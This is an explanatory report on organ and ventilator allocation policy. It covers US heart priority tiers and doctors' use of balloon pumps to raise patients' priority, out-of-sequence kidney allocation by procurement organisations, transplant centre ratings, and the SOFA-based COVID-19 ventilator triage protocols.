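The US sorts adults waiting for a heart into six priority tiers, called statuses, based mainly on the treatment they are receiving. A patient on a temporary balloon pump can qualify for status 2, while one living at home with an implanted pump is usually in status 4. After OPTN introduced the tiers in October 2018, the proportion of patients on a balloon pump before their transplant rose from 7.0 to 24.9 per cent, according to a 2020 study by Huckaby and colleagues that Anagnostides and colleagues cite. They see the rise as evidence that doctors were choosing treatments to raise their patients' priority. Some doctors may instead have been trying to compensate for the crudeness of the tiers.

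### Treatment as a sign of urgency

The previous system had only three tiers. Carmack (2023) told OPTN's board in *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements* that too many patients had reached the most urgent tiers, although their risks of dying differed greatly. Doctors were also requesting many exceptions. OPTN hoped that six tiers with more detailed criteria would ease both problems. The table gives a typical patient for each new tier.

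| Status | Typical patient |
|---|---|
| 1 | On ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body |
| 2 | On a balloon pump or another short-term pump inserted through a blood vessel |
| 3 | In hospital on high doses of drugs that strengthen the heartbeat, with continuous monitoring |
| 4 | At home with a stable implanted pump, or on the same kind of drugs without the monitoring |
| 5 | Also waiting for another organ |
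| 6 | Everyone else |

Treatment was a reasonable proxy for urgency because doctors generally reserve the most invasive support for patients who would die without it, and anyone can check whether a patient has a device. The obvious alternative, a risk score like MELD, needed laboratory data that became available only after the 2018 change, according to OPTN (2025).

The new tiers seem to have helped the sickest patients. *A Comprehensive Review of the 2018 United Network for Organ Sharing Policy Changes* reports that deaths in the most urgent group fell from 139 to 114 per 100 patient-years, and the median wait in the top tier from 112 to 39 days.

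The order was less reliable in the lower tiers. The Hospitalist describes a study in which patients in status 4 survived no better than those in status 6, and patients in status 5 did worse than those in status 4. Risk also varies within a tier. Anagnostides and colleagues found that, of the patients in the most urgent tier who died waiting, a quarter died within 13 days and another quarter after more than 118 days. But their data go back to 2010, so they include the old system's much broader top tier.

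### What a balloon pump was worth

A balloon pump is a catheter that doctors place in the aorta, where a balloon inflates and deflates to help the heart move blood. It is cheaper and easier to insert than other devices. The usual implanted pump, a left ventricular assist device (LVAD), requires major surgery, but the patient can go home and live with it for years.

During public consultations in 2016, commenters warned that putting balloon pumps in status 2 would encourage centres to use them. The committee responded by tightening the criteria. It also considered giving the pumps a lower status, but found that patients on them died at about the same rate as others proposed for status 2. Those patients had been treated under the old rules, when a balloon pump did not give a patient priority over one on closely monitored, high-dose drugs.

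Practice changed under the new rule. According to OPTN figures reported by Carmack, the share of patients on a balloon pump at transplant rose from 13 per cent to nearly 40 per cent, and balloon pumps accounted for 45 per cent of new status 2 listings. Fewer patients were on drugs alone. In the first three years, the death rate among waiting patients with balloon pumps moved away from the status 2 rate and towards the status 3 rate. The committee's 2016 check had been sound, but the new rule changed the group of patients that the check described.

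Anagnostides and colleagues note that a balloon pump can reduce blood flow to the abdominal organs, and that longer use is associated with bleeding. Doctors have since moved towards the Impella 5.5, a small pump placed inside the heart through an artery. That type of device also qualifies patients for status 2, so the incentive is the same.

### Gaming or correction

The change in death rates is good evidence that doctors began using balloon pumps on less seriously ill patients. The device was the same before and after 2018, so it cannot easily explain the difference.

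OPTN also checked whether doctors had tried drugs to strengthen the heartbeat before using a balloon pump. It examined 2,206 status 2 registrations with a pump from the first three years and found no qualifying attempt in 65 to 83 per cent, depending on which records it used. Some of these patients were emergencies, and others may have received drugs at doses that did not meet the criteria, so the figures do not measure how many cases were gamed.

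The tiers also underrate some patients. Someone with a trouble-free LVAD stays in status 4, although OPTN (2025) acknowledges that the risk of stroke, infection and bleeding increases the longer the device is in place. OPTN's *Escalation of Status for Time on Left Ventricular Assist Device* (2025) partly addressed this problem in June 2025 by letting patients qualify for status 3 after six years with an LVAD and status 2 after eight.

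A doctor choosing between the two devices also had to consider how soon each would lead to a transplant. In one study that Carmack cites, status 2 patients waited a median of six days. For a patient who could have either device, a few risky days on a balloon pump may well have been better than major surgery and years in status 4. Choosing the pump would then be good care under the rules, even if the patient was less ill than the tier implied.

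One way to tell whether doctors are gaming the formula or correcting it is to compare patients' conditions using information that does not depend on the treatment their doctors chose. If doctors are correcting it, the patients they move up should be in as much danger as others in the higher tier. Fatma, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Waitlist mortality risk (US-CRS score) distribution*, ran this kind of test on the exceptions that regional boards grant for hearts. Of 26,300 candidates listed between 2018 and 2024, 38.6 per cent used exception requests, and boards refused fewer than 5 per cent of the requests.

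The researchers used a 50-point score, the US-CRS, that uses mainly blood tests to predict a patient's risk of death. A score of 40 or more places someone in roughly the fifth of patients at highest risk.

| Share of patients scoring below 40 | With an exception | Without an exception |
|---|---|---|
| Status 1 | 33% | 2% |
| Status 2 | 41% | 19% |

Many exceptions in these tiers therefore went to patients at relatively low risk, but most went to patients at high risk. In statuses 3 and 4, patients with exceptions generally had higher scores than those without, as one would expect if doctors were correcting the formula.

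Of the status 2 patients without exceptions, two-thirds had balloon pumps and 81 per cent scored 40 or more, so most people on the pumps were probably very ill. They may still have been no sicker than patients in status 3, who had to wait behind them. In the top two tiers, the score also ranks only about 70 per cent of pairs of patients correctly. A more direct test would compare blood results from just before doctors inserted each pump in patients treated before and after October 2018.

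### When crossing the line is worth the risk

Computer scientists call the general problem strategic classification. A rule sorts people by features they can change with some effort, and those below a cut-off change them if the gain outweighs the effort. People further from the cut-off usually need more effort to reach it.

In this invented example, moving to status 2 raises a patient's chance of surviving to receive a heart by 7 percentage points. But an unnecessary pump may cause a fatal complication, and healthier patients get less benefit from the pump to offset that risk.

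| Patient | Gain from higher status | Net harm from the pump | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost ill enough to need a pump | 7 points | 1 point | +6 |
| Stable on drugs | 7 points | 3 points | +4 |
| Well enough to be at home | 7 points | 10 points | −3 |

A doctor who considers only the patient at hand would insert a pump in the first two cases. But pumps do not increase the number of donor hearts, so the 7 points that patient gains are lost by other people on the list, and the complications are a pure loss. If every centre does the same, the patients with pumps mostly compete with one another, so they lose much of the gain but still face the risk of complications.

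The designers can refit the rule to the new data, see how people respond, and refit it again. Anagnostides and colleagues note that this process is known to converge under certain assumptions. For hearts, the first step would be to move patients with balloon pumps to status 3, where their death rate now suggests they belong. An OPTN subcommittee rejected that idea because it would penalize patients for whom a balloon pump really was the best treatment.

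The subcommittee chose to demand more evidence instead. Except in emergencies, a centre would have to show that drugs had failed before it inserted a balloon pump. To keep the patient in status 2, it would have to show every 14 days that an attempt to remove the support had failed. The rule also covers other pumps inserted through a blood vessel, so that centres could not avoid it by switching devices. It leaves out devices such as the total artificial heart, because the surgery is too invasive for anyone to perform just to gain priority.

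After consultation, the committee added an exemption for patients in whom the drugs caused dangerous heart rhythms. The board approved the rule on 4 December 2023, but OPTN's policy notice set no effective date.

### Random audits

Centres already have to justify using devices with measurements of blood pressure and flow, but Anagnostides and colleagues think this leaves too much room for gaming. They recommend random audits, which in theory could deter gaming with only a few checks.

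That depends on the penalty. For the patient in the example who is stable on drugs, auditors would have to catch more than four cases in seven before the pump stopped being worthwhile, if failing an audit only sent the patient back to the lower status. If they caught only one in ten, doctors would need to face a further penalty that mattered to them as much as a 33-percentage-point fall in the patient's chance of survival.

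Audits may also come too late to affect the patient's status. With a median wait of six days, many patients would have their transplant before an audit began. Reviews of exception requests already have this problem, as the title of *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests* indicates. The penalty would then have to fall on the centre, and a severe one could discourage doctors from using pumps in patients who need them. Anagnostides and colleagues themselves warn that badly designed audits could have unintended consequences.

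### Scores based on blood tests

A score could reduce the incentive by relying less on treatment. Zhang, Narang and colleagues introduced the US-CRS for this purpose in *Development and validation of a risk score predicting death without transplant* (2024), calling the six tiers "susceptible to manipulation". The score predicts death within six weeks using five laboratory results, including measures of liver and kidney function, along with whether the patient has an LVAD and whether they have needed highly invasive short-term support such as ECMO. Its C-statistic was 0.76, compared with 0.67 for the six tiers.

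The score gives no points for a balloon pump. When Zhang and colleagues counted balloon pumps and similar devices as short-term support, the effect of that variable fell by 54 per cent. Patients on these devices were evidently in much less danger than patients on ECMO, although the two groups are in adjacent tiers.

Treatment can still affect the score indirectly. For instance, an LVAD may improve a patient's kidney function, which makes the same blood test harder to interpret. OPTN's heart committee raised this concern in March 2024. It also worried about bias in the waiting-list data, because the sickest patients tend to receive transplants first and then drop out of the data. The same bias may have affected the UK liver score.

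In *Exploring a New Framework for US Heart Allocation*, Lyden, White and Parker present a second version meant to address both concerns. They fitted it to 18,877 candidates, of whom 765 died and 923 left the list because they had become too ill. The model handles some blood test results differently for patients with LVADs and accounts for how long they have had the device. To reduce the bias, it gives extra weight to patients who were still waiting but resembled those who had received transplants. It still somewhat underestimates risk in status 2 and overestimates it in status 6.

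In August 2025 the committee heard that this version ranked patients better than the six tiers, with little effect on how far hearts travelled, but it made no decision. Members also discussed using the score within the exception system, which would let a board check a doctor's claim against the patient's test results. The OPTN meeting summary lists balloon pumps and Impellas among the devices defined for the model. If these devices earn points in the final score, doctors will again be able to raise a patient's priority by inserting one.

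### Policies that aim at years of life

A better measure of urgency would still leave out how much a patient gains from the transplant. In two papers from Carnegie Mellon University, the goal is instead the total years of life gained.

*Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation* (Anagnostides, Sollie and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator built from US records going back to 1987. Its models predict whether a centre will accept a heart, how long the heart will last and how long the patient would survive without it. The simplest policy tested gives each heart to the patient who would gain the most years of life from it. In simulation, this policy gained considerably more years than the six priority tiers. The total also rose when hearts were sent longer distances, though with diminishing returns, and when centres refused fewer offers. Waiting a day or two to allocate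 some hearts, so that several could be matched at once, also helped, but this would be possible only when doctors can maintain the donor's circulation.

The policy's weak point is its predictions. It counts the whole predicted life of the transplant, whereas the UK liver score stops at five years. But the model that makes the prediction has a C-statistic of only 0.600, where guessing would give 0.5, and the best existing models do about as well. The simulator also has no data on what would have happened to patients who received a heart in reality but would not have under the new policy. The researchers assumed that these patients would have stayed stable, which probably makes any policy that leaves very sick people waiting look better than it is.

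In the second paper, by Zilberstein and colleagues, a model learned to imitate an allocator with perfect foresight. It learns each patient's "potential", the value of keeping that patient available for a later organ, and the policy subtracts this from the immediate benefit. Suppose a type O heart would give a type AB patient 10 years and a type O patient 9. The AB patient ranks first on immediate benefit but can accept a heart of any blood type, so the model might give the AB patient a potential of 3 and the type O patient a potential of 0. The adjusted scores are then 7 and 9, and the heart goes to the type O patient.

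On past data, this method gained more years than either the six tiers or a version of continuous distribution whose weights the researchers had optimized. They point out that designers could choose a different goal, such as giving extra weight to disadvantaged groups.

Neither simulation includes doctors who change their patients' treatment in response to the new policy. Zilberstein and colleagues leave incentives to future work. A score without tiers removes the large gain in priority from crossing a single threshold. But if its survival predictions use information about treatment, doctors can still raise a patient's priority by changing the treatment, and a complex model could make it harder for outsiders to see which changes have that effect.

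### A rule that put children behind adults

Doctors in the UK had no such flexibility under a rule that affected children. The rule placed children behind adults in the queue for hearts from donors aged 16 or older, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). Child donors are rare, so older children and teenagers often depend on adult hearts of a suitable size. Urgently ill children waited up to five times as long as urgently ill adults, and so spent longer on mechanical support.

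Changing a child's treatment could not move the child ahead of the adults, so doctors and families campaigned against the rule. Members of Parliament debated it in late November 2026. On 2 December NHSBT announced that, from the following week, suitable hearts from adult donors would go first to children classed as urgent. It expects the number of children receiving heart transplants to rise by a third. The change does not add any hearts, so some adults will wait longer.

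## Performance measures for US organ agencies and transplant centres

A ranking helps patients only if people follow it. In the US, organ procurement organizations (OPOs) and transplant centres receive official grades for their results, and those grades can give them reasons to depart from the ranking. In 2024 OPOs skipped patients on the list for nearly 20 per cent of transplants from deceased donors, according to a *New York Times* investigation reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025). One kidney went to a man 3,557 places below the patient who had been in line for it.

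### What the 2020 rule counts

Each organ procurement organization (OPO) has had a monopoly in its region since the 1980s. Every year, thousands of organs from willing donors go to waste because nobody recovers or transplants them (Federation of American Scientists, *How to save thousands of lives & billions of dollars*, 2026). A federal rule completed in 2020 required OPOs to prove with data that they performed well enough to keep their contracts. It grades them on their donation rate (donors per potential donor in the region) and their transplant rate (organs transplanted per potential donor).

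An OPO that fails can lose its region to a competitor. The government can also remove an OPO for other reasons, such as unsafe practices. Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026) reports that it decertified a Miami organization in September 2025 for unsafe practices, errors and underperformance. HRSA (2026) reports that a case against Network for Hope, which serves Kentucky and parts of three other states, rests on safety failures the organization did not correct. In October 2026, Law360's *Organ Procurement Rule Could Spur 'Perverse Incentives'* reported that a Florida judge had allowed a federal rule for removing poorly performing OPOs to go ahead.

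An OPO gets the same credit towards its transplant rate whoever receives the organ. Suppose an OPO has 100 kidneys that are hard to place. Surgeons transplant 70 of them if staff work down the list, and 80 if staff go straight to a centre that rarely refuses. Skipping the list improves the OPO's grade, and ten more people get a kidney. Now suppose the OPO has 100 better kidneys, and surgeons would transplant 95 of them either way. Skipping the list would then lead to no extra transplants, but it would save staff hours of work without lowering the OPO's grade.

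### Leaving the list

Organs deteriorate outside the body, and an OPO may have to contact centres about hundreds of patients before a centre accepts. If staff fear losing a kidney, they can offer it directly to a centre they expect to take it. Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* that this centre can then give the kidney to any of its patients, whatever their priority. The centres that were skipped never learn that a kidney was available. OPTN (2024) defended this practice, called allocation out of sequence, as sometimes necessary to get an organ accepted and transplanted.

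Experts disagree about whether the rules allow an organ procurement organization (OPO) to bypass the list. Anagnostides and colleagues write that OPTN policy allows it when delay endangers the organ. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026) defines the practice as inconsistent with that policy. In either case, each OPO has been deciding for itself when to stop following the list.

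The practice used to be rare. Wilkerson's *AOOS Workgroup Update* (2025) estimates that it accounted for about 1 per cent of allocations in 2019 and 18 per cent in 2024. For kidneys, Anagnostides and colleagues cite a rise from 2 per cent in 2020 to 18 per cent in 2023. They also put the share for all organs at about 19 per cent in 2023, though *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*, in Becker's Hospital Review, gives that figure for 2024.

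Counts of out-of-sequence allocations vary because staff do not always use the official codes for skipped patients. Yu and colleagues also searched free-text comments for phrases such as "open offer", and found that 22.6 per cent of kidneys from deceased donors were allocated out of sequence in 2024.

### Two kidneys from one donor

OPOs say that they depart from the waiting list's order so that organs centres are reluctant to accept don't go unused. Yu and colleagues tested this explanation with 4,313 pairs of kidneys, each pair from a single donor, in which one kidney had gone to a patient in the normal order and the other had gone out of sequence. The donor's age and medical history therefore could not explain why only one of the two was allocated out of sequence.

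| Year | All kidneys transplanted out of sequence | Those whose pair went in order | Median place at which the OPO left the list for those kidneys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 328 | 97 | 393 |
| 2021 | 789 | 323 | 66 |
| 2022 | 2,089 | 881 | 46 |
| 2023 | 3,489 | 1,315 | 27 |
| 2024 | 4,595 | 1,698 | 28 |

In 2020 organ procurement organisations (OPOs) typically tried hundreds of places on the allocation list before departing from its order. By 2024 they did so after 28, having contacted about ten centres, although the quality of the kidneys had changed little. Only 15 per cent of the second kidneys from a donor in 2024 went to the centre that had just accepted the first, though that centre would seem the obvious one to try. Over the whole period, kidneys placed out of sequence travelled further than the same donors' other kidneys and spent a median of 24.1 hours without a blood supply, compared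 with 19.4.

The comparison has some gaps. National records do not show whether one kidney was damaged, and a centre willing to take one risky kidney may not want two. Right kidneys, which have a shorter vein and can be harder to transplant, made up 58 per cent of the kidneys allocated out of sequence. The study also included only transplanted kidneys, so it cannot show how many would have gone unused if OPOs had followed the list.

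Other evidence supports the OPOs' defence for some kidneys. *Contemporary prevalence and practice patterns of out-of-sequence kidney allocation* found that a third of the out-of-sequence kidneys in 2022 and 2023 had been refused at least 100 times. An OPO could reasonably conclude that offering those kidneys in list order had not worked. That conclusion is much harder to justify after 28 places on the list, when the donor's other kidney has already been placed.

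Patients who received a kidney out of order were more likely to be White or Asian, male, privately insured and college-educated than those who received the other kidney in order. Black patients received 40 per cent of the kidneys allocated in order and 32 per cent of those allocated out of order. Among recipients already on dialysis, the median time on it was 4.7 years for those who received kidneys in order and 2.7 years for those who received them out of order. Some difference in waiting was inevitable, because the kidney list ranks people largely by how long they have waited. But Yu and colleagues found no significant difference in how long the patients or their kidneys survived, so there was no clear survival benefit to compensate for skipping the list.

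### Whether skipping saved kidneys

The share of kidneys that went unused rose by 6.8 per cent between 2020 and 2023, as out-of-sequence allocation spread, according to Hooper Lundy's *New Study Finds Disparities in Out-of-sequence Distribution of Donated Kidneys* (2025). It should have fallen if organ procurement organisations (OPOs) were skipping patients mainly to place kidneys that would otherwise go unused. The rise does not prove that skipping failed, because OPOs were also recovering more kidneys of the kind that centres tend to refuse, and the share might have risen further without it.

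Kidney use rose when skipping declined. He and colleagues compared the year to October 2024 with the year to October 2025. The share of recovered kidneys that were transplanted rose from 69.7 to 72.0 per cent, while the share of transplanted kidneys that had been allocated out of sequence fell from 20.2 to 16.8 per cent, though not equally for all kidneys.

| Kidney quality index (lower is better) | Out of sequence, year to October 2024 | Out of sequence, year to October 2025 |
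|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 8.0% | 5.6% |
| 21–34% | 13.5% | 9.5% |
| 35–85% | 24.8% | 20.4% |
| 86–100% | 29.6% | 30.7% |

OPOs skipped the list less often for most kidneys but about as often for the worst ones, which are the most likely to need rescuing. This is consistent with much of the earlier skipping having been unnecessary. The evidence is not conclusive, because OPTN removed the donor's race and hepatitis C status from the index in October 2024, so the mix of kidneys in each band differed somewhat between the two years.

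### Did the federal rule cause the rise?

Anagnostides and colleagues say that closer monitoring of wasted organs since 2021 led OPOs to skip the list more often. The timing fits, and the rule gives OPOs a motive. But in March 2021 OPTN also changed kidney allocation, replacing local boundaries with circles of 250 nautical miles around the donor's hospital. *Increasing Discards as an Unintended Consequence of Recent Changes* (Mohan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports that this greatly complicated dealings between OPOs and centres. Each OPO had more centres to contact, which would have made skipping the list attractive however OPOs were graded.

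*The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions* notes that researchers have blamed both changes. He et al. also cite longer travel and more donors whose organs are hard to place. They date the start of the rise to 2019, before the government completed the rule.

Differences between OPOs also suggest that the rule is only part of the explanation. It applied to all of them, yet in 2022 and 2023 the share of kidneys allocated out of sequence ranged from 0 to 43 per cent. For livers, the range was 3.5 to 40.2 per cent, and 15 of the 57 OPOs accounted for half of the cases, according to HCPLive. Local habits and relationships with particular centres must have mattered too. A better test of the rule would compare OPOs in danger of failing with those safely above the standard, before and after 2020. The existing evidence shows that the rule made skipping more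 attractive, but not how much of the increase it caused.

### Federal scrutiny

The government began to act in February 2025, when the health secretary ordered OPTN to address the problem. HRSA then told OPTN to define out-of-sequence allocation in a measurable way by 3 June (dates from OPTN, 2025). It also halted work on continuous distribution for other organs until OPTN had dealt with the problem, according to HRSA's *A Year in Review*. In August, HRSA opened a public dashboard of possible cases by organization and presented it as a way to restore trust (*HHS Expands Oversight of Organ Transplant System with New Surveillance Tool*).

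Becker's reports that 15.2 per cent of allocations were out of sequence in June 2025. By early 2026 the figure was 9 per cent, less than half the 2024 level, according to Anagnostides and colleagues. OPTN's board heard in April 2026 that the decline suggested oversight had already changed behaviour. The 2020 rule was still in force, so it had not forced OPOs to skip patients as often as they had before the oversight.

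But the dashboard is itself a performance measure, and it depends on records that OPOs enter. HRSA (2025) warned of cases where a centre accepted an organ for one patient and then gave it to a backup candidate. The OPO typically changed the first patient's "yes" to a "no", so the record showed a refusal that never happened. There is no evidence that OPOs made such changes more often after the dashboard opened, but if they did, the fall to 9 per cent would overstate the improvement.

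OPTN is also working on a separate, faster route for kidneys that meet set criteria for being hard to place. Anagnostides and colleagues recommend a similar route with fixed triggers, such as a limit on the time an organ has spent without blood. This would still allow legitimate skipping while making other skips easier to identify. In April 2026, parts of OPTN's plan were still in development or on hold.

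### How centres earn their grades

Transplant centres have different measures. SRTR, the national transplant registry, publishes ratings of each centre on a five-tier scale twice a year. According to Anagnostides and colleagues, the ratings cover deaths on the waiting list, how quickly listed patients receive transplants, and graft survival, meaning whether the transplanted organ still works after one year. A centre with a poor rating can lose its contracts with insurers or even its certification.

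A centre may therefore be wary of accepting an organ that would help its patient. Suppose someone waiting for a heart has a 30 per cent chance of dying within a year, and an available heart would reduce that to 15 per cent. SRTR adjusts its ratings for risk, but if its model predicts that only 10 per cent of such transplants will fail, accepting 100 of them would leave the centre with five more failures than predicted. The centre would look worse even though the transplants had halved its patients' risk of dying. Anagnostides and colleagues say it is unclear whether the real adjustment is good enough to prevent this.

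They also found that small heart centres receive far fewer offers than large ones and accept them at a rate nearly 50 per cent higher. This pattern may have nothing to do with grades, because a large centre that refuses one heart can expect another soon. Some refusals may also correct a poor ranking, just as some doctors may have used balloon pumps to compensate for the crude heart tiers.

When a centre refuses organs, more of its patients may die while they wait, so the measure of deaths on the list should in principle counteract the incentive to be cautious. But a centre can protect itself on both measures by keeping very sick patients off its list. Each centre's committee decides whom to list, partly on subjective grounds, and SRTR's ratings do not cover the patients it turns away.

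### Patients who leave the list

A centre can also take a patient who is getting worse off its waiting list, so that if the patient dies, the death does not count as a waiting-list death. Anagnostides and colleagues examined records of US adults listed for a heart between 2010 and 2024. About 20 per cent left the list for reasons other than a transplant or death. Centres had classed more than a third of these patients, or roughly 7 per cent of everyone listed, as too sick for a transplant. For nearly another third, the only recorded reason was "Other".

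These figures show how much manipulation is possible, not how much occurs. A centre should remove someone from the waiting list if they have become too ill to survive the operation, because the heart could save another patient. The researchers acknowledge that it is impossible to establish what happened to the people in the "Other" category.

OPTN's reports on liver and lung policy count removals for sickness alongside deaths, which reduces the problem of removals hiding deaths. SRTR's *Program-Specific Report (PSR) Timeline* also lists a separate death rate for patients after they join the list, so a death after removal may still appear in at least one published figure.

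### The rise in May

Anagnostides and colleagues looked for signs that centres time their risks around the reporting periods for their ratings, which close in April and October. In data from 2010 to 2024, the number of heart transplants and the rate at which centres accepted offers both showed a statistically significant rise in May, just after the spring deadline. Centres might have postponed risky operations until a new period began, when they would have longer to make up for a failure.

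The researchers say that it would take a more rigorous causal analysis to attribute the rise to the deadline. The changes were small, acceptance rates stayed below 1 per cent all year, and the supply of hearts and the availability of surgeons also vary with the season.

SRTR's timetable gives a further reason for doubt. SRTR takes the data for a set of reports at the end of April, but the transplant rates and waiting-list death rates in its timeline cover January 2024 to December 2025. Delaying a transplant from late April to May would not move it into a different period for those measures. A heart transplanted in April would also not have a one-year result by the end of the month. Centres may still act as if the deadline mattered, but the benefit of waiting is less obvious than it first appears.

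Anagnostides and colleagues suggest replacing fixed reporting periods with continuous monitoring, which would remove any reason to wait for a deadline. They also propose better risk models, objective criteria for adding and removing patients, and a credit system that encourages centres to accept more organs.

### Public trust and the supply of organs

People who lose trust may withdraw as donors, which leaves fewer organs to allocate. Thousands removed themselves from donor lists after the *New York Times* published a series on organ donation in 2025, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *Here's who suffers most when thousands opt out of organ donor lists*. Anagnostides and colleagues link the drop in registrations to declining confidence in how the US allocates organs.

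The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an analysis of a small fall in kidney transplants in 2025 by the Kidney Transplant Collaborative, a group that promotes living donation. The analysis traced the fall to reports that staff had begun preparing a few patients for organ retrieval although they showed signs of life. Those retrievals did not go ahead, but the reports alarmed the public. Stories about skipped patients were probably not the main reason for the fall, but they appeared in the same year, so their effect is difficult to separate.

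HealthDay (2026) reports that the total number of transplants still rose slightly in 2025 because heart, liver and lung transplants increased. For kidneys, surgeons made up for most of the fall in recoveries by transplanting a larger share of the organs available. He and colleagues report that OPOs recovered 1,191 fewer kidneys from adult donors in the year to October 2025 than in the year before, but surgeons transplanted only 155 fewer.

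## Ventilator triage protocols in the COVID-19 pandemic

In March 2020, hospitals in New York City feared running out of ventilators, the machines that breathe for patients whose lungs are failing. The state already had a protocol for choosing who would get one. It ranked patients by an organ failure score and allowed a committee to take a ventilator from one patient and give it to another. Hospitals hardly ever used it. When researchers later applied it to patients' records from that spring, it tended to take ventilators from patients who were more likely to survive than those who received them.

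Ventilator triage protocols are part of crisis standards of care, the rules for emergencies so severe that hospitals cannot give everyone the usual treatment.

### New York's three steps

The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law's *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015) are voluntary and were written for an influenza pandemic. They aim to save the most lives, and count a life as saved if the patient survives the immediate illness, however long they live afterwards. The patient's doctor sends the clinical data to a triage officer or committee, who decides without meeting the patient.

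Step 1 excludes people who will almost certainly die very soon even with full treatment. *Simulating crisis triage* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists the criteria, which include burns that at most one patient in ten would survive and some kinds of cardiac arrest. An earlier draft also excluded people on dialysis, but the task force dropped that criterion because needing dialysis does not mean that someone is about to die.

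Step 2 uses the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score, which gives 0 to 4 points for each of six systems (lungs, liver, brain, kidneys, blood clotting and blood pressure). The total runs from 0, for normal function, to 24. The committee uses the total to assign each patient a colour. Red patients get ventilators first, then yellow. Blue patients get one only if any are left over.

Step 3 repeats the score after 48 and 120 hours on the ventilator, then every 48 hours. The cut-offs in this table come from *How Common SOFA and Ventilator Time Trial Criteria Would Have Performed* (Walsh, Pradhan and colleagues, 2022), which had to fill three gaps in the guidelines, including where to put a patient who scored exactly 7 on arrival.

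| Colour | On arrival | After 48 hours | After 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 7 or less | 11 or less and falling | 7 or less, down by at least 3 |
| Yellow | 8 to 11 | 7 or less and unchanged | 7 or less, down by 1 or 2 |
| Blue | 12 or more | 12 or more, or rising, or unchanged at 8 to 11 | 8 or more, or rising, or unchanged |

A blue patient keeps the ventilator as long as there are enough. If a red patient is waiting and no ventilator is free, the committee holds a lottery among the blue patients who have just been checked, and the loser's ventilator goes to the red patient. If there are no blue patients, the committee takes a ventilator from a yellow patient. Red patients cannot lose their ventilators. Families can appeal only on procedural grounds, for example if the committee overlooked clinical data.

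These rules could rank a fairly stable patient below a much sicker one. Someone who scored 3 at both 48 and 120 hours would be blue, while a new arrival with a score of 11 would be yellow.

### One patient under two protocols

Other protocols add points for illnesses the patient already had. Researchers in Maryland published one in 2019 that assigns 1 point for a SOFA score of up to 8, 2 for 9 to 11, 3 for 12 to 14, and 4 for anything higher. A severe long-term illness adds 4 more points, and patients with the fewest points get priority.

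*Winning the Lottery*, a 2025 comparison of allocation protocols, used nine invented patients. One is a 40-year-old man with metastatic breast cancer and a SOFA score of 8. Another is a 45-year-old nurse with no other illness and a score of 14.

| | Man with cancer, SOFA 8 | Nurse, SOFA 14 |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Yellow | Blue |
| Maryland | 1 + 4 = 5 points | 3 points |

The man ranks first under New York's protocol, and the nurse ranks first under Maryland's. Under Maryland's protocol, the man would on arrival rank behind every patient without a severe long-term illness, because those patients can have at most 4 points.

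Suppose that after 48 hours his score has fallen to 7. Under New York's protocol, he moves up to red. If his score is still 8, he moves down to blue and may lose the ventilator. Under Maryland's protocol, he stays at 5 points in both cases. His priority depends mainly on how his organs respond under New York's protocol, and mainly on his cancer under Maryland's.

The protocols differ because they have different aims. New York's protocol is based only on survival of the immediate illness, whereas the Maryland group also wanted to favour people likely to live longer afterwards. In *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators*, Wunsch and colleagues found similar differences when they applied two protocols to intensive-care patients from before the pandemic. They found that one protocol gave the lowest priority to 4.3 per cent of admissions and the other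 to 8.9 per cent, and that the two selected substantially different patients.

### Why SOFA was a poor way to rank COVID-19 patients

New York adapted its method from Ontario's 2006 plan. The clinicians advising the task force liked that a patient's access would depend on an objective measure of their own condition. Most of the score comes from routine tests and observations. In an August 2020 survey, 20 of the 26 COVID-19 triage policies also used some form of SOFA, according to ContagionLive's *SOFA Score Insufficient for Predicting COVID-19 Mortality Before Intubation*.

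But the score's developers published it in 1996 to describe organ failure in critically ill patients and follow it over time, as *Rationale and methodological approach underlying the development* (2025) explains. Patients with more failing organs die more often, so the score can help predict deaths in a mixed intensive-care unit. COVID-19 patients who needed ventilators mostly had one badly failing organ, the lungs, so their scores were close together and small differences between them meant little.

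According to NEJM, Raschke and colleagues tested the score on 675 ventilated COVID-19 patients in 18 US intensive-care units. They used each patient's worst results from the 48 hours before ventilation, roughly when a triage committee would need them. *COVID-19 Time of Intubation Mortality Evaluation (C-TIME)* reports a C-statistic of only 0.59, where guessing would give 0.5.

New York's colour bands predicted less well than the full SOFA score because they discarded detail. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,660 critically ill adults at 22 Midwestern hospitals, about 90% of whom had COVID-19. In the hospitals held out for testing, the full SOFA score had a C-statistic of 0.54 and New York's three bands had 0.51, hardly better than chance.

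The bands also produced many ties. In *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care through simulation*, Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024) examined 3,707 admissions in Rochester, New York, and found that 86 per cent were in the top band on arrival. If two patients picked at random from all these admissions had needed the same ventilator, about three times in four they would have been in the same band and a lottery would have decided between them.

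Missing tests could also raise a patient's priority. Researchers usually score a missing component as 0, meaning normal, and expect that hospitals would do the same in an emergency. The score therefore could not distinguish a healthy organ from an untested one. Walsh, Zhu and colleagues found in *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline During the Spring 2020* (2023) that 31 per cent of the patients who started in the red group lacked at least three of the six components. Only 20 per cent of them survived, about the same as in the blue group.

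### Protocols that hospitals hardly used

New York City had one documented case of ventilator rationing under the guidelines in the first wave, according to Walsh and colleagues' 2022 paper. Alaska and Idaho later activated regional crisis standards that allowed ventilator rationing. None of the 22 hospitals in Hermsen and colleagues' study activated crisis standards or ran out of ventilators.

A committee at Bellevue Hospital in New York had already used an adapted version of the Ontario plan in 2012, when Superstorm Sandy struck and the hospital expected to lose power within two hours. The committee chose six intensive-care patients who would get electricity from a backup generator.

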